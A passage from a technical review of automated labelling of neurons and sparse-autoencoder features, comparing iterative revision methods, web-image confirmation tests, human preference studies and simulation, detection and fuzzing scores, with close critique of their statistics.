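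The overall results are weaker than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando generated up to four revisions for each SAE feature and counted how often one of them outranked the original label. This happened for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if five equally good labels were ranked at random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time, which is about the rate for the two stronger models. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first for 37% of features, well above the 20% expected by chance. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on new texts.

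Revision took 13 model calls per feature instead of one, and about three minutes instead of seven seconds. With GPT-4o mini, it cost $0.0061 per feature instead of $0.0002, which is still only about $6 for a thousand features. The agent also labelled 14 ordinary neurons in a small network trained on Python code. Those labels correctly predicted the result for 75% of test prompts on average, but there was no one-pass baseline.

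### Training an explainer on the results of tests

Testing and revising labels in a loop for every unit takes a lot of compute. The alternative is to run the tests on some units and train an explainer on the results, so that it writes better labels on its own.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, tested 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o mini wrote the candidates, and a scorer predicted the neuron's activations from each one. Transluce kept the label whose predictions correlated best with the real activations on held-out text. This method chooses among labels without revising them, but the results show how much the quality of a single reply depends on luck. For one neuron, five candidates scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best one listed word fragments such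 as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", while the worst was about technical information and official documentation.

Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on the selected labels, used it to write 25 candidate labels for each of the subject model's 458,752 neurons, and published the best candidate for each neuron. Finally, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on the published labels for 8,000 neurons, and it scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. The procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron. On a subset of neurons that people had also labelled, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55.

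He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained on activations directly. Their explainer reads no example texts. It receives the feature's direction v, which the program adds to the explainer's own internal representation h of a placeholder word:

h′ = h + (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · v

The fraction scales v to the same length as h. The explainer is first trained to imitate Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote. It then writes six candidate labels for each of several thousand further features. A language model writes four texts from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on those texts.

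The best candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the strongest of those scoring at least 15% lower, so it tends to be a label that sounds reasonable but works less well. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, trains the explainer to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. He and colleagues ran two rounds of this, using the improved explainer to build the second set of pairs. The label for one feature changed from naval ships and their specifications (generative accuracy 0) to shipbuilding and naval history (0.8), and then to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy (1.0).

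On 300 unseen features in each of two layers of three subject models, the explainer's labels averaged 49% generative accuracy, compared with 43% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 41% for labels by GPT-5 and 27% for the default labels that the explainer first learned to imitate. For the two smaller subject models, each training stage took about an hour on one GPU, and making each set of preference pairs took three or four hours. Once trained, the explainer produces a label in a single pass. However, it has to be built from a version of the subject model, so each new subject model requires training a new explainer.

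### What a loop can and cannot repair

The loop is best at correcting labels that are too broad or wrong. GPT-5 labeled one feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a text written to match that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer labeled it as film titles containing the word "Hates", and a text full of such titles activated it strongly.

Labels that are too narrow are harder to detect. Inputs made to fit a label can measure its precision but not its recall. If a neuron responds to all dogs, pictures of Pembroke corgis will activate it every time, and the label "Pembroke corgi" will get a perfect score. Only an input outside the label, such as a picture of a poodle, can reveal the mistake. LINE has no step for finding such inputs, though its language model may happen to propose one. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does test controls, but the language model that proposes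 the label also has to propose the controls.

A loop can also return one concept when the neuron responds to two. LINE labeled one neuron "Bouvier des Flandres", a breed of dog, which scored 2.25. The label leaves out "organ", which came second with 2.16. For this reason, Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend that auditors report the whole scoreboard.

A test also cannot confirm a concept that the explainer never proposes. LINE labeled one feature of an image classifier "graduation attire", but pictures of graduation attire activated the feature less than the images from a rival method did. Zaigrajew and colleagues attributed this partly to the starting list, which contained nothing close to what the feature responds to. LINE can sometimes do well even with a poor starting list. When they kept only a random tenth of the class names, its score on CoSy fell by at most 0.06, and the language model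 supplied up to 58% of the final labels. But those networks were for everyday photographs, where a general language model has a good chance of guessing the concept.

A correct concept can fail the test if the image generator can't depict it. The generator could not interpret "weighted axis", one of the labels proposed for the weightlifting neuron, so that label's low score is weak evidence about the neuron. The same could happen with medical or satellite images, which general-purpose generators may draw badly. A wrong label can also pass if the generated pictures include something it doesn't mention. For example, most pictures generated from the label "people walking in the rain" would show open umbrellas and activate the invented umbrella neuron, so the loop would accept that label unless a model also requested pictures of people in raincoats.

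### Whether selecting on a score inflates it

Choosing the label with the highest of several noisy scores makes that label look better than it is. If 25 labels are equally good and each measured score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 0.20 on average. With five labels, the excess is about 0.12. Choi and colleagues found that the best label's score rises steadily and predictably with the number of candidates, but it would rise somewhat even if all the candidates were equally good.

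Scoring the winner again on new data removes this kind of luck, and Choi and colleagues set aside a third portion of their text for testing. But new data can't remove bias in the scorer. The scorer had picked the automated labels from 25 candidates, so they suited its biases, while the human labels were not selected this way. The automated labels' higher score, 0.61 against 0.55, therefore does not establish that they describe neurons better than human labels do.

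A more demanding check is to score the labels with a different test from the one used in the loop. The table compares average results before and after revision for three of the methods.

| Method | Compared with | Test similar to the loop's own | Different test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | Best concept on the starting scoreboard | Generated pictures: 0.90 to 0.95 | Correlation on real photographs: 0.045 to 0.047 |
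| SAGE | One-pass labels from GPT-5 | Generative accuracy: 0.30 to 0.59 | Predictive accuracy: 0.64 to 0.71 |
| SAEExplainer | Labels it first learned to imitate | Generative accuracy: 27% to 49% | Matching labels to the feature's effects: 59% to 67% |

In the last test, a program amplifies the feature while the subject model writes, and a language model uses only the label to pick the resulting text from three sets. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

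The gains are smaller on the different test in every row. The measures have different scales, so this alone doesn't prove inflation, and the automated scores have flaws of their own. LINE's results give stronger reason to suspect it, though. The loop barely changed the correlation on real photographs, and in three of the six networks the best starting concept did better than the final label. LINE and CoSy also used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE to another generator, its score on CoSy fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the correlation stayed almost the same. LINE still beat the older methods on CoSy, but more than half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect existed before the language model proposed anything.

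SAEExplainer does better. It beat the Claude labels by about five points on both tests, so its advantage extends beyond the score it trained on. But He and colleagues also varied how many candidate labels the explainer wrote per feature during training, and more candidates meant stronger selection for activation. As the number rose from two to ten, generative accuracy kept rising and the score for matching the feature's effects kept falling. They suggest that selecting for the strongest activation narrows the label and loses some of the feature's broader meaning. One of their labels names particular libraries and classes of the Dart programming language. A text written from it reached an activation of 136, when the highest on record for that feature was 81. He and colleagues count this as a success, but such a label may be more useful for writing text that strongly activates the feature than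 for describing the text that normally activates it.

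## Tests on newly collected images and with human judges

An iterative method tests labels on model-generated inputs, so a poor image generator can spoil the result. Dalal and colleagues at Kansas State University instead tested labels on pictures from a web search. They compared labels for the same neurons from GPT-4, CLIP-Dissect, and ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), the program behind their symbolic concept induction. The same research group also asked people to choose between descriptions written by GPT-4, ECII and other people.

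### Three labellers for one network

Dalal and colleagues studied a ResNet50V2, a standard image network, which they trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene. Six are indoors (kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms and conference rooms) and four are outdoors (streets, highways, skyscrapers and building facades). The network classified 86% of the validation photographs correctly. Fourteen of the 64 neurons in the late layer they examined never activated on the labelling photographs, which left 50.

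ECII uses the object tags that annotators attached to each photograph, but not the scene category. It links each tag to the Wikipedia class of the same name, then searches for a class or combination of classes that separates the positives from the negatives. A label such as "footboard, chain" means that both objects are present. The search is heuristic because DL-Learner, a more exact program, can't handle a hierarchy of 2 million classes. ECII ranks its candidates by coverage, the share of examples that a label classifies correctly, and the researchers took the top one.

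GPT-4 received the same kind of tags but had two disadvantages. Its prompt included only one negative example per type of scene, while ECII used all of them. Barua's short paper about a doctoral project, *Concept Induction Using LLMs*, reports that the researchers also picked one of GPT-4's three answers at random. CLIP-Dissect needed no tags, but it used only 22 different words for the whole layer.

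### The confirmation test

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and downloaded up to the first 200 results. They ran 80% of these images through the network and reserved the rest for a second test. The target rate is the share of the label's own images that activate the neuron. The non-target rate is the share that activate it among images collected for the same labeller's other labels. A label counted as confirmed if its target rate was at least 80%, regardless of its non-target rate. Dalal and colleagues call this threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

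The second test was a Mann–Whitney U test on the reserved images for each confirmed label. It ranks all the images by activation and checks whether the target images rank higher than chance would explain. It doesn't assume that activations follow a bell curve, which is useful because many of them are exactly zero.

The papers are inconsistent about what counts as activating a neuron. The table notes give a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the figures can't be based on that threshold. For neuron 1, 28.9% of the images for other labels counted as activating, but a later table in the 2026 paper puts only 0.5% of such images above 60% of the maximum. For many neurons, that later table lists the original rates under activation above zero, which is consistent with the original figures counting any activation above zero.

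The confirmation test is lenient because any activation counts. Even by this standard, some labels failed. For example, fewer than 4% of the new images for "plank, casserole" activated that label's neuron even slightly.

### Neuron 1 from label to test

ECII labelled neuron 1 "cross_walk". The search for that label returned 233 images, of which 186 went into the first test and 47 were reserved. The neuron activated on 165 of the 186, a target rate of 88.7%, and on 28.9% of the images for other labels. It also activated on 43 of the 47 reserved images. The median activation was 4.13 for these 47 images and zero for the images for other labels, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

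GPT-4 labelled the same neuron "Street Scene", with a target rate of 92.1% and a non-target rate of 29.9%. CLIP-Dissect labelled it "restaurants", which failed the test with rates of 32.1% and 33.9%. The test confirmed the other two labels and gives almost no reason to prefer one over the other.

Dalal and colleagues show some of the crosswalk images that didn't activate the neuron. Most are computer-generated, and one shows mainly sky and a sign. They also show non-crosswalk images that did activate it, which came from searches for "central_reservation" (the strip that divides a road), "road, car" and "fire_hydrant". They suspect that the neuron was responding to other parts of the road, which would fit "street" better than "crosswalk". The published non-target rate pools the images for all the other labels, so it doesn't show how often a street without a crossing activates the neuron.

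A non-target rate near 30% also makes the neuron a poor detector of either concept. If p is the share of images that show the concept, T the target rate and F the non-target rate, then

precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose one image in ten shows a crosswalk. Among 1,000 images, about 89 of the 100 with a crosswalk would activate the neuron, as would about 260 of the 900 without one. About a quarter of the activations (89 of 349) would therefore come from images with a crosswalk. The result for "Street Scene" is the same. Precision for crosswalks would be 75% if half the images showed one and 3% if one in a hundred did.

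Dalal and colleagues overlook this when they treat the non-target rate as the chance that a detection is wrong. For example, 12.4% of images for other labels activated neuron 62 above 20% of its maximum. They infer that at most about 12.4% of activations this strong are false detections of a buffet. But if 1% of images showed a buffet, more than 90% of these detections would be wrong, even if every buffet image activated the neuron this strongly.

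### Counting only stronger activations

A higher cut-off makes neuron 1 more selective. Dalal and colleagues measured non-target rates at four cut-offs on the web images, and then on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the source of the training images. They paid online workers to add missing tags to these photographs, so that images with an untagged crosswalk would not count as non-targets. The table shows the share of images without a crosswalk that activated neuron 1.

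| Activation, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Web images | ADE20K photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| Above 20% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A higher cut-off also misses some crosswalks. Dalal and colleagues list target rates only for the lowest cut-off, but if half of the crosswalk images passed a cut-off of 40% and one image in ten showed a crosswalk, precision would be almost 80% at the web images' non-target rate and only about 36% at the ADE20K rate. The ADE20K rate may be higher because those photographs include more streets without crossings.

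Dalal and colleagues conclude that the non-target rates carry over from web images to ADE20K, because they were usually lower on ADE20K. They were lower for most concepts at the lowest cut-off, but at the 40% cut-off, 8 of the 21 concepts they count as confirmed, including "cross_walk", had a higher rate on ADE20K. At the 60% cut-off, their test of the overall decrease narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). Requiring several neurons with related labels to activate together also lowers the non-target rate.

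### Whether GPT-4 or ECII did better

The ranking depends on what one counts. The first two rows of the table are the published results, and the last two come from the published rates for each neuron.

| | GPT-4 | ECII | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 27 | 20 | 8 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 14 | 19 | 5 |
| Average non-target rate of confirmed neurons | 49% | 56% | 54% |
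| Confirmed neurons with a non-target rate below 50% | 15 | 7 | 3 |

GPT-4 had the most confirmed neurons, despite its handicaps. GPT-4 and ECII both succeeded on 16 neurons, only GPT-4 on 11, and only ECII on 4. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence in GPT-4's favour. Dalal and colleagues nevertheless rank ECII first, mainly because it produced more distinct labels. Barua similarly writes that the neuron tests of GPT-4's concepts "did not yield promising results".

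Several neurons can respond to the same thing, so counting distinct labels penalises a labeller even for correct repetition. GPT-4's repetition is still a weakness. Of its 27 confirmed labels, 22 name one of the classifier's output classes, sometimes with an extra word. GPT-4 labels four neurons "Living Room", four "Street Scene" and three "Urban Street Scene". Merging near-duplicates such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene" would reduce the 14 distinct labels to 11.

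These labels may be correct, because the layer is close to the output and its neurons help to separate the ten classes. But they add little to the list of classes. ECII can be more specific. It labelled neuron 41 "open_fireplace, coffee_table", while GPT-4 labelled it "Living Room". ECII's label had a lower target rate than GPT-4's (89% against 95%), but also a much lower non-target rate (16% against 42%).

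Even that comparison is imperfect, because each labeller's non-target images come from its own other labels. GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect both labelled neuron 49 as a bedroom neuron, and bedroom images activated it about 96% of the time in both tests. Non-target images activated it 36% of the time in GPT-4's test and 56% in CLIP-Dissect's. Since the neuron and the concept were the same, this gap must come from the choice of non-target images. The method also appears to count images for "Urban Street Scene" as non-targets for "Street Scene", which would inflate GPT-4's non-target rates.

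Other neurons show how little a confirmation can establish:

- For neuron 38, the test confirmed "bathroom" from CLIP-Dissect and "Living Room" from GPT-4, each with a target rate above 90%. The neuron may respond to something common in furnished rooms, or to both kinds of room separately.
- For neuron 33, both labellers chose bathroom. CLIP-Dissect's images gave a target rate of 80.7%, which passed, and GPT-4's gave 74.4%, which did not.

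With about 160 images per label, a target rate near 80% has a standard error of about three points, so labels close to the cutoff pass or fail partly by chance.

ECII's failures suggest that coverage barely predicts how well a label will do on new images. Its labels failed for 30 of the 50 neurons, yet average coverage was about 0.99 both for the labels that passed and for those that failed. "Flooring, fluorescent_tube" had a coverage of 1.000 but a target rate of 38%, and "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 but a target rate of zero. For neuron 1, ECII's third choice, "bushes, bush", had a coverage of 0.993, just below the 0.994 for "cross_walk", but only 48% of its images activated the neuron. ECII searches 2 million classes and combinations of them, so some will fit a small set of positives by accident.

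Some of ECII's labels may have failed because of the test images. A search for "Living Room" probably returns whole rooms, much like the training photographs, but a search for "jar" may return a jar on a plain background. Words such as "stem" and "slope" are also ambiguous. The comparison therefore favours labellers that name scenes, as GPT-4 usually did. Barua acknowledges that images from Google can misrepresent what a neuron responds to.

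### Checking the statistics

All 8 CLIP-Dissect labels and 19 of the 20 ECII labels passed the Mann–Whitney test at the usual 5% level, as did 25 of the 27 GPT-4 labels by the published count. One of GPT-4's two failures looks like a misprint. Dalal and colleagues give neuron 31, "Urban Street Scene", a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a two-sided p-value of 0.0164. A zero seems to be missing, and the label should have passed.

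The p-values for ECII appear to be one-sided, which makes them half as large as two-sided values. For example, neuron 49 has a z-score of −2.58 and a p-value of 0.0049, but the two-sided p-value would be 0.0099. Doubling the ECII p-values would not change which labels pass at the 5% level.

Dalal and colleagues also miscount the distinct labels that passed for two labellers. They report 19 for ECII, but the correct number is 18 because "building" failed on the only neuron it was given to. They report 12 for GPT-4, but the correct number is 14 because the two labels that failed on one neuron, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", passed on others. ECII therefore leads by four labels, not seven.

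Bergamin, who reviewed the 2026 paper for the journal, asked whether so many tests needed a correction. The simplest one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Applied to each labeller separately, it leaves 25 neurons for GPT-4, 17 for ECII and 8 for CLIP-Dissect, so most of the results remain significant.

A statistically significant difference can be of little practical use. Neuron 43, which ECII labelled "central_reservation", activated on 97.5% of the reserved target images and 85.4% of the non-target images. The p-value is below 0.00001 because the target images activated the neuron more strongly on average. Someone who knew only that the neuron was active could infer very little about whether the image showed a central reservation.

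### Concept activation analysis

Dalal and colleagues also tested whether a concept can be recovered from the whole layer rather than from one neuron. For each concept, they collected images with and without it and recorded the activations of all 64 neurons. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the two groups using only those activations. One version uses a flat boundary between the groups (a concept activation vector, or CAV), and the other allows a curved one (a concept activation region, or CAR). The table shows the average accuracy on held-out images.

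| Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Flat boundary (CAV) | Curved boundary (CAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECII | 69 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 87.6% | 88.9% |

Comparing each pair of sources under both versions takes six tests. Two had p-values below 0.05. ECII did better than GPT-4 with the flat boundary (p = 0.031), and CLIP-Dissect did better than GPT-4 with the curved one (p = 0.049). Neither difference is significant after a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008 for six tests, or after the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

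GPT-4's lower average comes partly from a few vague labels. The flat-boundary classifier was right only 67% of the time for "Indoor Home Setting", but 99% of the time for "Eyeglasses". Dalal and colleagues point out that the best 22 of ECII's concepts average 96%, which is higher than the average for CLIP-Dissect's 22, but choosing the best third of a list would raise almost any average.

The analysis also can't show whether a label belongs to a particular neuron. None of the 87 test images for "paper_towels, jar" activated the neuron with that label, but the classifiers that used all 64 neurons identified images for this pair of objects with 84% and 91% accuracy. The layer therefore contains enough information to identify these images, but that information evidently doesn't come from the labelled neuron.

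### The symbolic method on a second dataset

The ADE20K results all come from one trained network, ResNet50V2. Bergamin thought its success looked odd because it reached 86% validation accuracy, while the closely related ResNet50 reached only 27% and InceptionV3 51%. Bergamin asked whether the training settings were suitable and suggested a lower learning rate or longer training.

A repeat of the experiment gives some support to that concern. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) applied ECII to a network trained on SUN2012, another collection of scene photographs. With the same learning rate and stopping rule, InceptionV3 was the best network this time, with 93% validation accuracy, so its low score on ADE20K may reflect a bad training run.

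Sen Sarma and colleagues used the same ten scene classes as before, except that snowy mountains replaced conference rooms. They again labelled 64 neurons and tested each label on web images, this time up to 100 per label. ECII's labels passed the 80% rule for 32 neurons, compared with 20 on ADE20K, and 29 of these also passed the Mann–Whitney test. "Crosswalk" appeared again, with a target rate of 81%, rising to 95% on the reserved images, and a non-target rate of 23% on both sets.

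The replication shows that ECII's first result extends beyond one network and dataset, but it shares the original test's weaknesses. The average non-target rate of the confirmed neurons was about 53%, close to the earlier 56%. The reserved set had only about 20 images per label, and on those images the target rate fell below 80% for five of the 32 neurons. ECII also repeated labels more often this time, assigning "snowy_mountain" to six neurons. That label is one of the classifier's output classes, so language models are not the only labellers that give neurons the names of output classes. Sen Sarma and colleagues did not test GPT-4 or CLIP-Dissect, so the comparison between labellers still covers only one network.

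### Human judges

People preferred GPT-4's descriptions to ECII's, although the descriptions were of scenes, not neurons. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, used 45 pairs of image sets, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs in each set. For each pair, GPT-4 and ECII used the object tags to list seven concepts that distinguished the first set from the second. The human lists came from three people who looked at the photographs without tags. These lists started with concepts that all three people mentioned, then added those that two mentioned, then random picks from the rest until there were seven.

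The researchers recruited 300 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at both sets of photographs with two of the lists, and chose the list that better represented what the first set had and the second did not. Each participant judged 15 pairs of sets, with three comparisons for each, and also answered five questions designed to catch people who weren't paying attention. Barua and colleagues excluded 35 participants who failed more than one of these, which left 265. (Their breakdown of the attention checks adds up to 310 people, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

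| Comparison | Preferred list | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human and ECII | Human | 83% |
| Human and GPT-4 | Human | 69% |
| GPT-4 and ECII | GPT-4 | 63% |

Each row summarises 3,975 choices. Barua and colleagues also used a Bradley–Terry model, which turns such choices into a score s for each type of list:

probability that list i beats list j = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

They fitted the model separately for each of the 45 pairs, with ECII's score fixed at zero. The average score was 1.77 for the human lists and 0.72 for GPT-4's, and all the differences were statistically significant.

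Results for individual pairs varied a lot around the averages. GPT-4's list beat ECII's for 31 of the 45 pairs, lost for 12 and tied for 2. It also beat the human list for eight pairs. For the bakery, GPT-4 wrote "Bakery Shop", "Pastry Display" and "Bread Shelf", and participants preferred its list to the human one by 63 to 21. The human list included "Woman", which has little to do with bakeries. ECII's list had "Bread" and "Cake" but also "Ceiling", "Floor" and "Wall".

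GPT-4 did badly when it named something that wasn't in the scene. Its list for a beauty salon included "Public Transport", and participants preferred ECII's list, which included "Hair dryer" and "Mirror", by 66 to 22. The mistake may have come from tags such as "streetcar" and "trolley car". Barua and colleagues suspect that asking for seven concepts led GPT-4 to add irrelevant ones, and that a shorter list might have been clearer.

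The study is good evidence that people usually find GPT-4's descriptions of the difference between two sets of photographs more accurate than ECII's. It is much weaker evidence about neuron labels. Every set contained a single type of scene, so a good description only had to name that scene or what is typical of it, which GPT-4 tends to do. A neuron's positives can come from several types of scene and share only one object, or a texture that has no tag. Participants also judged the lists on the same photographs used to produce them, so the study did not test whether a description predicts new examples.

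Barua suggests that the concepts people find most meaningful may not always best describe what a neuron responds to. Neuron 56 may be an example. GPT-4 gave it the unusually narrow label "Toilet Brush", which few people would choose to describe a bathroom. But 95% of toilet brush images activated the neuron, compared with 35% of the images for GPT-4's other labels.

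## Predicting activations on held-out examples

The tests on web images start from a label, collect pictures that fit it and check whether they activate the neuron. Researchers who label neurons in language models usually start instead from held-out text for which they have already recorded the neuron's activations. They give a second language model (the scorer) the text and the label, but not the activations, and check whether it can predict where the neuron activates. This test can expose labels that are too narrow, because it can include text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the label.

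### Simulation

In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. OpenAI introduced the method in its 2023 work on GPT-2 XL. The scorer reads the label and a passage, and estimates the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. A program then averages the eleven possible answers, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each one. If the scorer puts 70% on 10 and 30% on 0, for example, the prediction is 7. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the true activations a across all the tokens:

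ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this kind of labelling, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose each word in "Please don't stop at the bus stop" is one token, and the feature's activation is 8 on the first "stop" and zero on every other token.

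| | Please | don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Predicted from "the word 'stop'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.65 |

The correct label gets a perfect score even though the scorer predicted 10 instead of 8, because correlation ignores scale. The broad label does worse only because the sentence contains a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature. If the test text were instead ten 20-word passages, each with one activating "stop", and only one passage also had an inactive "stop", the broad label would score 0.95. EleutherAI therefore considers simulation biased towards recall.

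### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that an SAE feature is zero on almost every token, so most of the variation in its activations comes from whether it is active at all.

In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages at a time, and predicts whether the feature activates anywhere in each passage. The table shows possible results for two faulty labels of the "stop" feature.

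| Passage | Activates the feature | Answer from "the word 'stop'" | Answer from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| We won't stop until it's done | Yes | Yes | No |
| Don't stop now | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bus stop is closed | No | Yes | No |
| She bought two lemons | No | No | No |

Each label gives three correct answers out of four. The first is too broad, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67, while the second is too narrow, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. If another sentence about shopping replaced the one about the bus stop, the broad label would get everything right.

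Fuzzing mainly tests whether a label identifies the right tokens, rather than the right contexts as in detection. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. To make the incorrect versions, EleutherAI marks randomly chosen inactive tokens, matching the average number of active tokens per passage. In "We won't *stop* until it's done", the mark (shown here by italics) is correct, and in "Don't stop *now*" it is wrong. The label "the word 'stop'" is enough to judge both correctly, although it leaves out the condition about "don't" and "won't". A label such as "encouragement to keep going" might do well on detection, but it gives the scorer little reason to choose "stop" over "now".

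A label can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature of Gemma 2 9B as linking verbs in formal or descriptive text. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised marked words such as "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because most passages contain such verbs and the label doesn't help the scorer tell which passages activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily recognise a marked web address but had difficulty predicting which parts of it activated the feature.

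Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test where possible. The newer tests also cost less. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with Llama 3.1 70B would cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

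Some researchers ask for a rating instead of a prediction. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus rate activating text on a scale from 0 (the concept is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). This measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It can't reveal that a label is too broad, because the rated text would not include the uses of "stop" where the feature is inactive.

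### Simulation scores for neurons

The first large set of results was discouraging. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how OpenAI ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that activated each neuron most to generate its label. OpenAI then scored the labels both on random text alone and on a mixture of random and strongly activating text. Random text is more representative, but most neurons activate so rarely that a small sample of it contains few activations to predict. The scores were generally low on random text and higher on the mixture.

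Choi and colleagues give OpenAI's average score as 0.151. A correlation of that size means that a linear prediction accounts for about 2% of the variation (0.151 squared). Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 labels, or roughly one in 300, reached 0.8, and OpenAI called most of those neurons "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply for larger subject models.

OpenAI also tested whether the problem was the choice of single neurons as the unit to label. A program started with a random weighted combination of a layer's neurons, labelled it, and had the scorer predict its activations. The program then adjusted the weights to raise the correlation with those predictions, and repeated the process with a new label. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored an average of 0.718 on the mixture of texts, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. The procedure optimises the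 score directly, so some of the gain may be specific to the scorer. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the layer contained patterns that GPT-4 could describe but that single neurons did not match well.

Transluce's labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 0.61 on a subset of neurons, but much of the difference between that score and 0.151 may come from the test. Choi and colleagues scored each label on 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones, using a model they had fine-tuned to predict activations from labels like these. When they scored the same labels with an ordinary prompted model, Llama 3.1 70B, the average fell to 0.38, and the average for human labels fell from 0.55 to 0.34. Transluce's labels still scored higher than the human ones, but simulation scores depend so much on the scoring model that those from different studies are hardly comparable.

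### Neurons compared with SAE features

Paulo and colleagues used the same explainer and scorer to compare neurons with SAE features. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the neuron or feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activations, and 100 that didn't. Guessing would be right half the time. To make the neurons sparser, they counted a neuron as active only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active on that token. The table gives median accuracies.

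| Subject model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
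| Control | Untrained SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Control | Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The features did much better than the neurons in both models. A detection score of 0.83 means about 166 correct answers out of 200. The Llama neurons did no better than the features of an autoencoder with random weights. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had earlier found the same ranking in a smaller model, where a person rated features and neurons without knowing which were which.

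These results seem to contradict those of Choi and colleagues, who found good labels for many neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. The most likely explanation is that the two studies chose passages differently. Choi and colleagues tested mostly the strongest activations, and labelled a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Paulo and colleagues drew equally from the whole range. Both results would follow if a neuron responds to one recognisable thing when it is very active and to many unrelated things when it is moderately active. Choi and colleagues also kept the best of 25 labels, while Paulo and colleagues used the label from a single reply.

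Sparsity may also explain some of the gap. There are 262,000 features, and fewer than 60 are active on a typical token, so the average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens. Each Llama layer has 14,336 neurons, so even if only 32 count as active on each token, the average neuron is active on 0.22% of tokens, about ten times as often. The more often a unit activates, the more varied its passages are likely to be, and the harder they are to cover with one short label. Scores rose when Paulo and colleagues reduced the number of active neurons from 256 to 32, though only by a few points. The comparison is good evidence that short labels predict features better than neurons, but it doesn't show which is the better unit for studying a model's computation. Arora and colleagues found that neurons did as well as features for that purpose.

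### Strong and weak activations

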